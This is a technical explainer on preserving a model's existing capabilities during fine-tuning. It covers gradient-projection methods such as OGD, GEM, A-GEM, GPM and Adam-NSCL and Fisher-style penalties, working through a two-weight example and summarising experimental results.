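# Null-space projection and diagonal Fisher constraints for preserving capabilities during fine-tuning

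## What fine-tuning can damage, and what a retain constraint asks

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient and repeats this, typically thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. We write θ for the vector of all the weights, θ₀ for its value before fine-tuning, and Δ = θ − θ₀ for the change.

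Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained network, with new and usually much narrower data. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a coding assistant, or to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The new loss covers only the new examples, so a step that lowers it may raise the error on everything else, and nothing in gradient descent prevents that. When a network loses earlier abilities through training on something new, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traces the first observation of it to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

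A retain constraint is a rule or penalty that limits how much training can change a model's behaviour on a retain set, a collection of examples representing what fine-tuning should leave unchanged. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would disturb the retained behaviour. The Fisher penalty instead discourages changes to the weights that matter to that behaviour. It takes each weight's importance from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights.

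### How much goes missing

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. Afterwards, the accuracy of one model, SmolLM3-3B, on biomedical test questions was 21 percentage points higher. But its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (such as writing in lower case or opening with a given phrase), fell from 71% to 9%. Across all six pairings of model and subject, scores on the four benchmarks that require written answers fell by an average of 35 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the researchers scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by less than half a point.

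The models had mostly become terse. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the fine-tuned SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Much of what benchmarks record as forgetting may therefore be a change in how the models respond, with their knowledge still intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for models trained on an artificial grammar: fine-tuning quickly stopped them from generating text with certain rules, but their ability to interpret those rules decayed only after much longer training. This complicates the choice of a retain set, because one made only of multiple-choice questions would have missed nearly all the damage to Shi and colleagues'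 models.

The damage also depends on ordinary training settings, such as learning rate and batch size. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick software tools and fill in their arguments, a task on which it began at 41%. At a high learning rate it reached 67%, but its average over six general benchmarks dropped from 65.0 to 54.3. At a fifth of that learning rate, with fewer examples per step, it reached 66% and the average dropped only to 63.5. Any trial comparing a retain constraint with plain fine-tuning therefore needs a well-tuned plain run, or the benefits of a smaller learning rate will be attributed to the constraint. Tuning did not always prevent large losses, though. On American bar exam questions, the plain run with the best balance of gain and loss gained 23 points and lost 10.

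Severe forgetting is also not the norm in the models that companies release. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 further-trained models with their earlier versions, counting the questions that each model got right before the training and wrong after it. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and it was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge.

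### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is ½(output − target)². The old task has input (1, 1) and target 2. Training starts at θ₀ = (1, 1), where the model's output on the old task is 1 + 1 = 2 and the loss is zero. The new task has input (1, 0) and target 3. At θ₀ the model's output on the new task is 1, so the loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

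For this loss, the gradient is the error times the input, (output − target)·(x₁, x₂). At the start of training on the new task, it is −2·(1, 0) = (−2, 0). The gradient's second entry is always zero because the new input's second entry is zero, so gradient descent raises θ₁ and never changes θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ₁ goes from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on, approaching 3. Training converges to (3, 1), which fits the new task exactly.

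The old input now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. The old loss has risen from 0 to 2, as much as the new loss fell.

Every pair of weights with θ₁ = 3 fits the new task, whatever the value of θ₂. On a linear problem like this, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022). From (1, 1), it reaches (3, 1) and misses (3, −1), which fits both tasks because 3 − 1 = 2.

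### A limit or a price

Write L_new for the loss on the new data and L_ret for the loss on the retain set. The aim is then to

minimise L_new(θ) subject to L_ret(θ) − L_ret(θ₀) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance, the amount of damage the developer will accept. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, pose the problem of correcting facts inside a language model in this form, with a more general measure of distance between the two retained losses. In the two-weight example with ε = 0, the point (3, 1) breaks the constraint and (3, −1) satisfies it.

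This is a hard constraint: the new task may take whatever it can get inside the limit and nothing beyond it. The common alternative folds the retained loss into the objective,

minimise L_new(θ) + λ·[L_ret(θ) − L_ret(θ₀)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty puts a price on forgetting and sets no ceiling, so training will still accept a large loss on the retain set if the new task repays it. Developers rarely know in advance which λ will yield the forgetting they can live with, and they find it by trial. A tolerance is easier to interpret, but it can be expensive. When Joshi and colleagues allowed the bar exam model at most 2 points of forgetting, the best plain run that qualified had gained 7 points on the exam, where the unrestricted one had gained 23.

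Penalties change the objective, while gradient projection changes how training optimises it, a distinction Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) draw in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. They trained a network on five image tasks in turn while keeping all the earlier data in the mix, which serves as an ideal penalty. Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply at each switch before it recovered, so a good objective can lead to a good final model without preventing temporary forgetting during training. It is unclear whether projection fixes this, since combining it with replayed old data brought no consistent benefit in their experiments.

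Even if the constraint holds throughout fine-tuning, the model can still forget things. L_ret is an average, so it can stay the same when the model loses one fact and learns another. Harmon and colleagues object to averaged benchmark scores for the same reason, since knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. There may also be no way to learn the new task without losing old capabilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, until it had little capacity to spare. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, a stronger penalty preserved more of its English only by reducing how much its Spanish improved. A model of the same size with less prior training improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

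### Safe directions and costly ones

Whether an update does harm depends on its direction as well as its length. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for (1, 1) and (2, 0) it is 1·2 + 1·0 = 2. The two-weight model's output is the inner product of its weights and its input, so changing the weights by Δ changes the output by the inner product of Δ and the input. Plain training's Δ = (2, 0) therefore raises the old output by 2.

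Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when their inner product is zero. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector whose entries are the inner products of the matrix's rows with the original vector. For example, the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1 sends (1, −1) to (0, 0). The set of all vectors that a matrix sends to zero is its null space, which for this matrix is every multiple of (1, −1). The same matrix sends (1, 1) to (2, 2), which has the same direction and twice the length. A vector that a matrix only scales is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor, here 2, is its eigenvalue. The vector (1, 0) is not an eigenvector because the matrix sends it to (1, 1), which has a different direction.

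The exact null space is often too small to be useful. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) sends only the zero vector to zero, but it shrinks (0, 1) to a hundredth of its length. An approximate null space also includes directions that the matrix scales by no more than a threshold the user picks.

### The retained loss near the starting point

Checking L_ret after every candidate update would be slow, and both tools replace it with an approximation around θ₀. The Taylor expansion to second order is

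L_ret(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L_ret(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient of the retained loss at θ₀, and gᵀΔ is its inner product with the weight change Δ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. ΔᵀHΔ is the inner product of Δ with HΔ.

Projection can keep each update orthogonal to g, which makes the first-order term gᵀΔ zero, or it can keep the model's outputs fixed. The Fisher penalty uses the second-order term but replaces H with a simpler matrix.

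The two-weight example shows why projection needs its second starting point. The model fits the old task exactly at θ₀, so the error and the loss gradient g are both zero, and every update is orthogonal to g. The output's gradient there is still nonzero, because it equals the input (1, 1). The Hessian H of the old loss is the all-ones matrix from above. For Δ = (2, 0), HΔ = (2, 2) and ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ · 4 = 2, which is exactly the rise in the old loss. The expansion is exact here only because the loss is quadratic in the weights.

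If θ₀ is a local minimum of the retained loss, the gradient g is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. To second order, forgetting is then ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is zero only when Δ lies in the null space of the Hessian H. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive a hard constraint from this, and a penalised version for when the null space is empty or leaves too little room to learn the new task. There is usually some room, because most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero.

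Both assumptions are doubtful for large language models. Developers seldom train these models to a minimum, and a retain set is only a stand-in for the original training data, so g need not be zero. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring retention with a quantity whose first-order term is zero by construction. The harder problem is that the approximation holds only near θ₀. Methods that depend on it performed poorly when Lanzillotta and colleagues deliberately pushed the solutions of successive tasks further apart.

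### Replay, KL penalties and LoRA

Studies of either method often compare it with simpler ones. Replay mixes examples from the old tasks, or stand-ins for those examples, into the new training data. A KL penalty adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the loss, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's on chosen inputs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them that has far fewer parameters.

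The KL penalty is closely related to the expansion above. Shi and colleagues show that the penalty and its gradient are both zero at θ₀, so for small changes it reduces to ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H depends only on the chosen inputs. Their results depended heavily on those inputs. IFEval scores still fell by 43 points on average when they applied the penalty to the new training answers, but by under 3 when they applied it to the original model's own replies to general instructions. The penalty also covered about ten times as much text in the second case.

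The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA reduces forgetting. In Shi and colleagues' trials, models trained with LoRA forgot about half as much as those trained with full fine-tuning and learned a third as much. Marek and colleagues switched a 205-million-parameter model's training from general web text to mathematics, and found that it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

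Replay and KL penalties both process retained examples throughout training, which doubled the number of sequences per step in Shi and colleagues' set-up. This was manageable for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps. Ikram and colleagues consider a different case, where a handful of edits must leave a very large body of behaviour unchanged. In that case, a developer can compute curvature information once and reuse it for many later edits without another pass over the retain set.

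## Projecting updates away from the retained tasks' gradients

In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent broke the old task by stepping along (2, 0). The component of that step along the old input (1, 1) is (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), a step that does not change the old output. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), a training method for neural networks based on this subtraction.

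### The projection rule

From here on, g is the gradient of the new loss at the current weights. Suppose there are several gradients to protect. An update that is orthogonal to each of them is also orthogonal to every weighted sum of them, and the set of all those sums is their span. Choose vectors of length one that are orthogonal to each other and have the same span, and make them the columns of a matrix U. Then Uᵀg lists the inner products of g with these vectors, and U(Uᵀg) is the part of g that lies inside the span. The rule removes that part,

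g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

and training takes the step −ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

The Gram–Schmidt procedure builds U. It keeps the first protected gradient, subtracts from each later one its components along the earlier results, and finally divides each result by its length. For example, if a model with three weights has the protected gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the component of the second along the first is (½, ½, 0), and subtracting it leaves (½, −½, 1).

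Skipping this procedure gives wrong answers when the protected gradients overlap. For g = (1, 1, 1), subtracting the component along each original gradient separately leaves (−1, 0, 0), which is orthogonal to neither. Using the orthogonalised pair leaves (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is orthogonal to both. If a gradient is nearly a linear combination of the earlier ones, little of it remains after the subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in safety training and drops such a gradient when its remaining length is below a threshold.

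Sun and colleagues also prove that −g̃ is the steepest descent direction that satisfies the constraints. Let v be any unit vector orthogonal to all the protected gradients. A small step along v changes the new loss at the rate gᵀv. The gradient g is the sum of U(Uᵀg), which lies in the span of the protected gradients, and g̃, which is orthogonal to that span. Since v is also orthogonal to the span, gᵀv = g̃ᵀv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g̃ᵀv ≥ −‖g̃‖, with equality only when v points opposite to g̃.

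To first order, the plain step lowers the new loss by η‖g‖², and the projected step lowers it by η‖g̃‖². In the two-weight example, g is (−2, 0) and g̃ is (−1, 1), so the squared lengths are 4 and 2, and the new loss initially falls half as fast with projection. With a learning rate of 0.5, the projected steps move the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), then to (1.875, 0.125), and the old output stays at exactly 2 throughout. The weights converge to (3, −1), which fits both tasks.

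Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) show in *The Ideal Continual Learner* that this works for linear regression in general, with OGD converging to weights that minimize the new task's loss among all those that solve the old tasks. They assume that some set of weights solves all the tasks. This assumption would fail if the new task had input (1, 1) and target 3, which would contradict the old task. The new task's gradient would then lie entirely in the protected span, so g̃ would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

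### Gradients of outputs and gradients of losses

OGD protects the gradients of the network's outputs. Protecting the gradient of the old loss instead fails when the model has learned the old task well, because that gradient is then close to zero. By the chain rule, the loss gradient on one example is the output gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared loss, that derivative is the error, output minus target. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the outputs are logits, the raw scores that are converted to class probabilities. The derivative for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both derivatives shrink to zero as the model fits the example.

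The two-weight example starts from a perfect fit, where the old loss gradient is zero, so projecting against that gradient would subtract nothing. A perfect fit does not make the output gradient zero.

Protecting every output requires storing one gradient per example and class. Farajtabar and colleagues stored only the gradient of the correct class's logit, which worked slightly better than the alternatives they tried. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they stored 200 gradients per task, and storing more brought diminishing returns.

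A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position, so protecting each output separately is impractical. Sun and colleagues instead compute one averaged loss gradient for each of a few small datasets that represent general abilities. This requires very few vectors but constrains the model much less, because the average loss can stay the same while individual answers get worse.

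Averaged loss gradients are also useful only while the model is away from a minimum of the loss on the retain set, as language models usually are. As the model approaches a minimum, the averaged gradient shrinks and its direction depends more on which examples are in the batch.

### GEM and A-GEM

OGD prevents any first-order change in the protected outputs, including improvements. Hess and colleagues note this drawback and add that each new task has a smaller space to learn in than the one before. Such methods do especially badly when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

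An earlier method forbids only the harmful changes. In Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, the learner keeps a few examples from each old task. At every training step it computes the gradient g_k of the loss on the examples from each old task k. A step −ηg̃ changes that loss by about −η·g̃ᵀg_k, so the loss does not rise, to first order, as long as g̃ᵀg_k is zero or positive. If g already satisfies this for every old task, GEM leaves it alone. Otherwise it uses the nearest vector that does:

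minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃ᵀg_k ≥ 0 for every old task k.

This problem has one unknown per weight, about 1.1 million in one of the paper's experiments. But the solution always has the form g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k zero or positive, so only one number per old task has to be found, which means at most 19 numbers with 20 tasks. Most of the computation goes into calculating the old tasks' gradients at every step.

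Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the pooled memory of all old tasks and computes its loss gradient, g_ref. If gᵀg_ref is negative, the update becomes

g̃ = g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref)·g_ref.

This is the projection rule with one protected vector, applied only when the two gradients conflict. A-GEM ran about 100 times faster than GEM and used about a tenth of the memory. It protects any single task less, because it allows a step that harms one old task if the average loss across old tasks falls. Chaudhry and colleagues found, as they expected, that GEM had less forgetting on the worst-affected task, while A-GEM had higher average accuracy.

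Because both methods use loss gradients, they can fail to protect the old task on the first step, as the two-weight example shows. At (1, 1) the old loss gradient is zero, so A-GEM detects no conflict and takes the plain step. With a learning rate of 0.5, this leads to (2, 1), where the old output is 3 and the old loss gradient is (1, 1). A-GEM then begins to project, which holds the old output at 3, and training ends at (3, 0). The old loss there is ½, compared with 2 after plain training and 0 after OGD. The projection does not undo the damage from the first step, but a smaller learning rate limits it. At 0.05, the final old loss would be a hundred times smaller.

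### Finite steps and stale gradients

In the two-weight model the output is linear in the weights, so an orthogonal step of any length leaves the old output unchanged. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so a projected step can still change an old loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this change is of order η², even when the old loss's current gradient lies in the protected span. It is the curvature term of the Taylor expansion, ½η²g̃ᵀHg̃. Halving the learning rate cuts the damage per step to a quarter, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total damage roughly halves.

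For example, suppose a model's output is the product θ₁θ₂, starting at (1, 1). The gradient of the output is (θ₂, θ₁), so the direction orthogonal to it is (θ₁, −θ₂). A step in this direction that raises θ₁ by 10% and lowers θ₂ by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Twelve of these steps bring θ₁ just past 3 and lower the output from 1 to 0.89. With steps of 1%, θ₁ takes about 110 steps to reach 3, and the output falls only to 0.99.

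Those numbers assume that the gradient is recomputed at every step, but OGD computes the output gradients only once, at the end of the old task, and then discards the data. In the product model, the stored gradient would stay (1, 1), so training could move in the direction (1, −1) as far as the point (3, −1), where the output is −3.

Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a network with many more weights than it needs has a solution to both tasks close to the old one, where the stored gradients are still nearly correct. Because OGD relies on staying close to the old solution, it is sensitive to the learning rate, and in their experiments it sometimes performed worse than A-GEM at large learning rates.

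Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, measured the effect of using stale gradients. Their variant, OGD+, saves some old examples and uses them to recompute gradients after every task. They trained a small network on 15 digit-recognition tasks, each rotating the images by a further five degrees. OGD lost an average of 17.8 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, and OGD+ lost 8.6. When the tasks randomly shuffled pixels instead of rotating images, OGD lost 9.7 points and OGD+ lost 6.0. On two photograph-classification benchmarks, where the networks had far more weights per training example, recomputing the gradients made no clear difference.

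Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that the basis also goes stale in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer safe replies, which lowered its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 3.33% to 1.57%. Projection with a fixed basis did not help (1.50%), but when they recomputed the basis every five steps, the score was 3.35%. These are small differences on a test where the model scores close to zero. Other benchmarks were less consistent, and the model with the fixed basis scored highest on MMLU.

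GEM and A-GEM avoid stale gradients by recomputing them at every step. They therefore need access to old examples throughout training, as replay does.

### Memory

Each protected gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and 200 of them take up 2.8 terabytes. OGD stores more gradients with each task it protects, and every training step requires an inner product with each stored gradient. *FOGO* (2026) describes both the storage and the computation as prohibitive for large models. For this reason, Bennani and colleagues had to use smaller networks in their photograph experiments.

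For linear regression, Peng and colleagues avoid this growth by storing the directions that are still free, whose number can only fall as tasks accumulate. This doesn't help in a large network, because nearly all of the billions of directions are free at the start. The practical options are to protect a few averaged gradients or to use the structure of individual layers, where a much smaller matrix of layer inputs is enough.

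### Adam can undo the projection

The proof that −g̃ is the best allowed step assumes that the optimiser takes that step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Suppose this halves the step for θ₂, turning (1, −1) into (1, −0.5). The inner product with (1, 1) is now 0.5, so the old output changes again.

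A controlled experiment by Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, shows how large the effect can be. They protected the leading singular directions of each weight matrix, which are roughly the input and output patterns the matrix amplifies most, rather than the directions OGD protects. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps to memorise eight examples, which every version did almost perfectly, and then measured the loss on unrelated sentences.

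| What they projected | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Adam's step | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting Adam's step (third row) was clearly best. The last row also has no leakage but did much more damage, plausibly because its steps were longer. When Adam receives only the small projected gradient, it scales it up to its normal step size, whereas projecting after Adam removes most of the step and nothing scales it back up. Part of the third row's benefit may therefore come from moving the weights less.

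Projecting after Adam has a theoretical drawback as well: the result may no longer be a descent direction for the new loss. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) proposes measuring orthogonality in the geometry that Adam's rescaling induces. If D is the diagonal matrix of Adam's rescaling factors, one step that respects both requirements is

Δ = −ηD(g − U(UᵀDU)⁻¹UᵀDg).

Multiplying the step by Uᵀ gives zero, so the step is orthogonal to the protected gradients. It also never raises the new loss to first order. When D halves the second entry, the step in the two-weight example is again along (1, −1). The formula ignores momentum, which is Adam's average of past gradients. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that momentum built from projected gradients stays orthogonal to the protected directions while the basis is fixed. But after the basis is refreshed, momentum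 can still contain components along newly protected directions.

A different problem arises with partial projection, which removes only a fraction α of the protected component to leave more room for learning. Along a protected direction, the gradient shrinks by the factor 1 − α. If Adam computes its squared-gradient average from this smaller gradient, its divisor shrinks by the same factor, so the update stays as large as it was without projection. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this effect in a model with 256 million parameters. At α = 0.5, the effective learning rate along protected directions rose by a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted factor of 2. The cancellation is exact only when the protected direction coincides with a single weight. Full projection (α = 1) avoids the problem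 because it leaves no gradient along the protected direction for Adam to scale up.

Their repair uses the projected gradient for Adam's numerator and the original gradient for the divisor. On a sequence of eight text domains, the forgetting scores were 12.6 for plain training, 11.0 for projection with ordinary Adam and 9.1 for the repaired version. On a harder sequence whose domains overlapped more, the repair with a fixed α did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2), and it helped only when α fell automatically as the overlap grew. The repair would also fail on the two-weight problem, because the original gradient for θ₂ is always zero there, so Adam would divide the projected gradient by a number close to zero and take a very large step.

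### When projection provably prevents forgetting

Bennani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, OGD forgets nothing about the examples whose gradients it has stored, however many tasks follow. The proof applies in the neural-tangent-kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks. As the layers of a suitably initialised network become wider, each weight needs to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the output gradients stay constant throughout training. The output is then linear in the weights:

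f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The network can still be a complicated function of its input x. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their output gradients. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. In the running example, the kernel between the two tasks' inputs is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1, so training on the new input changed the old output.

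In this regime, the theorem follows almost immediately. Every OGD step is orthogonal to the stored output gradients, so the total weight change Δ is too. Because the gradients stay constant, the output on a stored example changes by ∇fᵀΔ = 0. With enough memory to store every old training example, the old training error does not change. Bennani and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error for unseen data. Their bound for plain gradient descent includes a term for forgetting that the OGD bound lacks.

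In their experiments, wider networks forgot less about stored examples, which is the direction the theory predicts. But real fine-tuning doesn't closely match the theorem's conditions. Output gradients drift in networks of finite width, as the gains from OGD+ show. Sun and colleagues also had to refresh their basis, but this is weaker evidence of drift in output gradients, because loss gradients change even in a linear model as its errors change.

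Drift does not explain all of the forgetting either. In a bird-classification benchmark with 1,166 weights per training example, forgetting with OGD was still 13 points, and recomputing the gradients did not help. The theorem covers only stored examples, which were a small part of the data.

Even if it were feasible, storing the output gradients for all of a language model's training text would be undesirable. These models have billions of weights but learn from trillions of tokens, so the gradients could span every direction in weight space. Projection would then preserve every output but leave no direction in which to learn.

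## Projecting updates into the null space of a layer's inputs

The gradient of a whole network has no simple pattern, but the part belonging to a single layer does. Most of a network's weights sit in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W to give the output Wx. Let δ be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix δxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. For x = (1, 1) and δ = (3, −1), its rows are (3, 3) and (−1, −1), both multiples of x. Over a batch, these matrices add up to

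G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …,

so every row of G is a weighted sum of the inputs. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that this holds for any loss, because the choice of loss affects only δ. In a language model, every token position supplies one input to the layer.

A weight change ΔW alters the layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. If every row of ΔW is orthogonal to x, then ΔWx = 0 and the output stays the same. The two-weight model is a linear layer with one output, and its retained input is (1, 1), so ΔW must be a multiple of (1, −1), the same direction that OGD produced.

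### From one layer to a deep network

Changing one layer of a deep network can change the inputs of every later layer. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves by induction that these inputs stay the same for a given set of data if each layer's change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every input x recorded at that layer, on that data, before fine-tuning. The first layer's inputs are the data themselves, which do not depend on the weights, so its outputs stay the same. The activation function maps equal outputs to equal inputs, so the second layer also receives its recorded inputs, and its own ΔW leaves its outputs unchanged. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the network's final output.

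This guarantee is stronger than OGD's because it does not depend on small steps. A layer is linear in its own weights, so any sum of allowed steps is also allowed, and the recorded inputs remain valid.

The proof requires every trainable part of the network to satisfy the rule. Changing a bias, which adds a constant to an output, breaks it. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and trained the normalisation layers only on the first task. Wang and colleagues let the normalisation layers keep learning under a penalty, so their guarantee was no longer exact. Attention and residual connections don't themselves break the guarantee, because they only combine quantities that the rule already holds fixed.

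The rule also forbids some harmless changes. The earlier model with output θ₁θ₂ amounts to two one-weight layers in a row. At (1, 1), with a retained input of 1, both layers have an input of 1, so neither weight may move. Yet moving to (2, ½) would leave the output at 1, because the change in the second layer would compensate for the change in the first. The rule does not account for this because it constrains each layer separately. A later section proves that the directions it allows are a subset of those along which the retained loss has no curvature.

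### The algorithm

For each linear layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the retained examples through the model before fine-tuning and record the layer's inputs. These N vectors, with n entries each, form the columns of a matrix K.
2. Compute the second-moment matrix C = KKᵀ/N, which has n rows and n columns.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, scaled to length one. They are orthogonal to each other, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared component of the retained inputs along it.
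4. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold, make them the columns of a matrix V, and compute the projector P = VVᵀ.
5. During fine-tuning, replace each gradient matrix G with GP, which removes the protected directions from every row.

KKᵀ gives the same directions orthogonal to the retained inputs as K does. If an eigenvalue of KKᵀ is zero, the inputs' average squared component along its eigenvector is zero, so every retained input is orthogonal to that eigenvector. In the two-weight example, KKᵀ is the all-ones matrix from earlier, and the projected step matches OGD's.

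The matrix C can be accumulated batch by batch, and its size does not depend on how much text is used. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer that fact-editing methods modify has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so C has about 206 million entries, 3.5 times as many as the layer's gradient. The procedure needs no labels because it uses only the layer's inputs.

### When no direction is completely free

The exact null space of C is usually useless because it contains only the zero vector. This happens once the retained inputs include n linearly independent vectors, which span the whole space. A few long documents contain more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, and the usual Wikipedia sample for fact editing has tens of millions of tokens. The inputs may lie mostly along a few directions, but small variations along the others are enough to make every eigenvalue positive. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note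 in *BetaEdit* that C typically has full rank in practice. Every practical method therefore uses an approximate null space, which makes the guarantee approximate too.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and C has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.0001. If the weights of one output change by 10v, where v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the output for an input x changes by 10vᵀx. The mean square of this change over the retained inputs is 100vᵀCv = 100λ. This is 0.01 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 and 400 along the direction with eigenvalue 4, so the typical changes are 0.1 and 20. An eigenvalue threshold of 0.01 would allow the first change and block the second.

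The mean squared change in output can be small even when a rare input's output changes a lot. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 can mean that every retained input has a component of 0.01 along that direction, or that one input in 10,000 has a component of 1 and the rest have none. In the second case, a weight change of length 10 along that direction would move the rare input's output by 10. Small errors also add up. A hundred such weight changes in the same direction make a change of length 1,000, which raises the mean squared change in output from 0.01 to 100.

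In a deep network, these errors also undermine the induction, because if the first layer's outputs shift slightly, the second layer's inputs no longer exactly match those used to compute its projector.

### Gradient Projection Memory and Adam-NSCL

Saha and colleagues' method, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), stores the protected directions instead of the free ones. After the first task, it records the layer inputs for a small random sample, between 100 and 300 examples in their experiments. It then keeps the smallest set of leading directions that holds a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length, typically between 95% and 99%. In the three-input example, the direction with eigenvalue 4 holds 80% of the total, so a 95% share also protects the direction with eigenvalue 1. With the stored directions as the columns of M, training uses

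G − GMMᵀ.

After each further task, GPM removes from the new inputs whatever M already covers and adds the leading directions of the remainder.

GPM reached an average accuracy of 93.9% on ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits. OGD reached 82.6% and used about 400 times as much memory. Training on all ten tasks at once reached 96.7%.

Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, keeps a running average of C over all tasks so far and projects onto its low-eigenvalue directions. It projects the step that Adam proposes, which avoids the leak described in the previous section. To prove that the projected step lowers the new loss, they treat Adam's step as if it were the gradient, so the proof does not strictly cover Adam, but the training losses did fall in their experiments. Some newer work projects the gradient instead, as Hu and Zhou (2026) do for the layers that convert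 image features into inputs for a language model in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*. Their argument that old outputs barely change assumes plain gradient descent, so it would not carry over to Adam.

Peng and colleagues call GPM and Adam-NSCL two sides of the same coin, since a basis for the protected space determines the free space and vice versa. The approximations differ, though. GPM keeps every direction it stores. Adam-NSCL keeps a running average, so a direction used only by the first of twenty equally large tasks ends up with a twentieth of its original eigenvalue and may fall below the threshold for protection.

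Adam-NSCL's threshold is a multiple, a, of the smallest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues measured the cost of loosening it on two image benchmarks, where forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks:

| Benchmark | a | Forgetting (points) | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 10 | 1.6 | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 50 | 3.0 | 75.0% |
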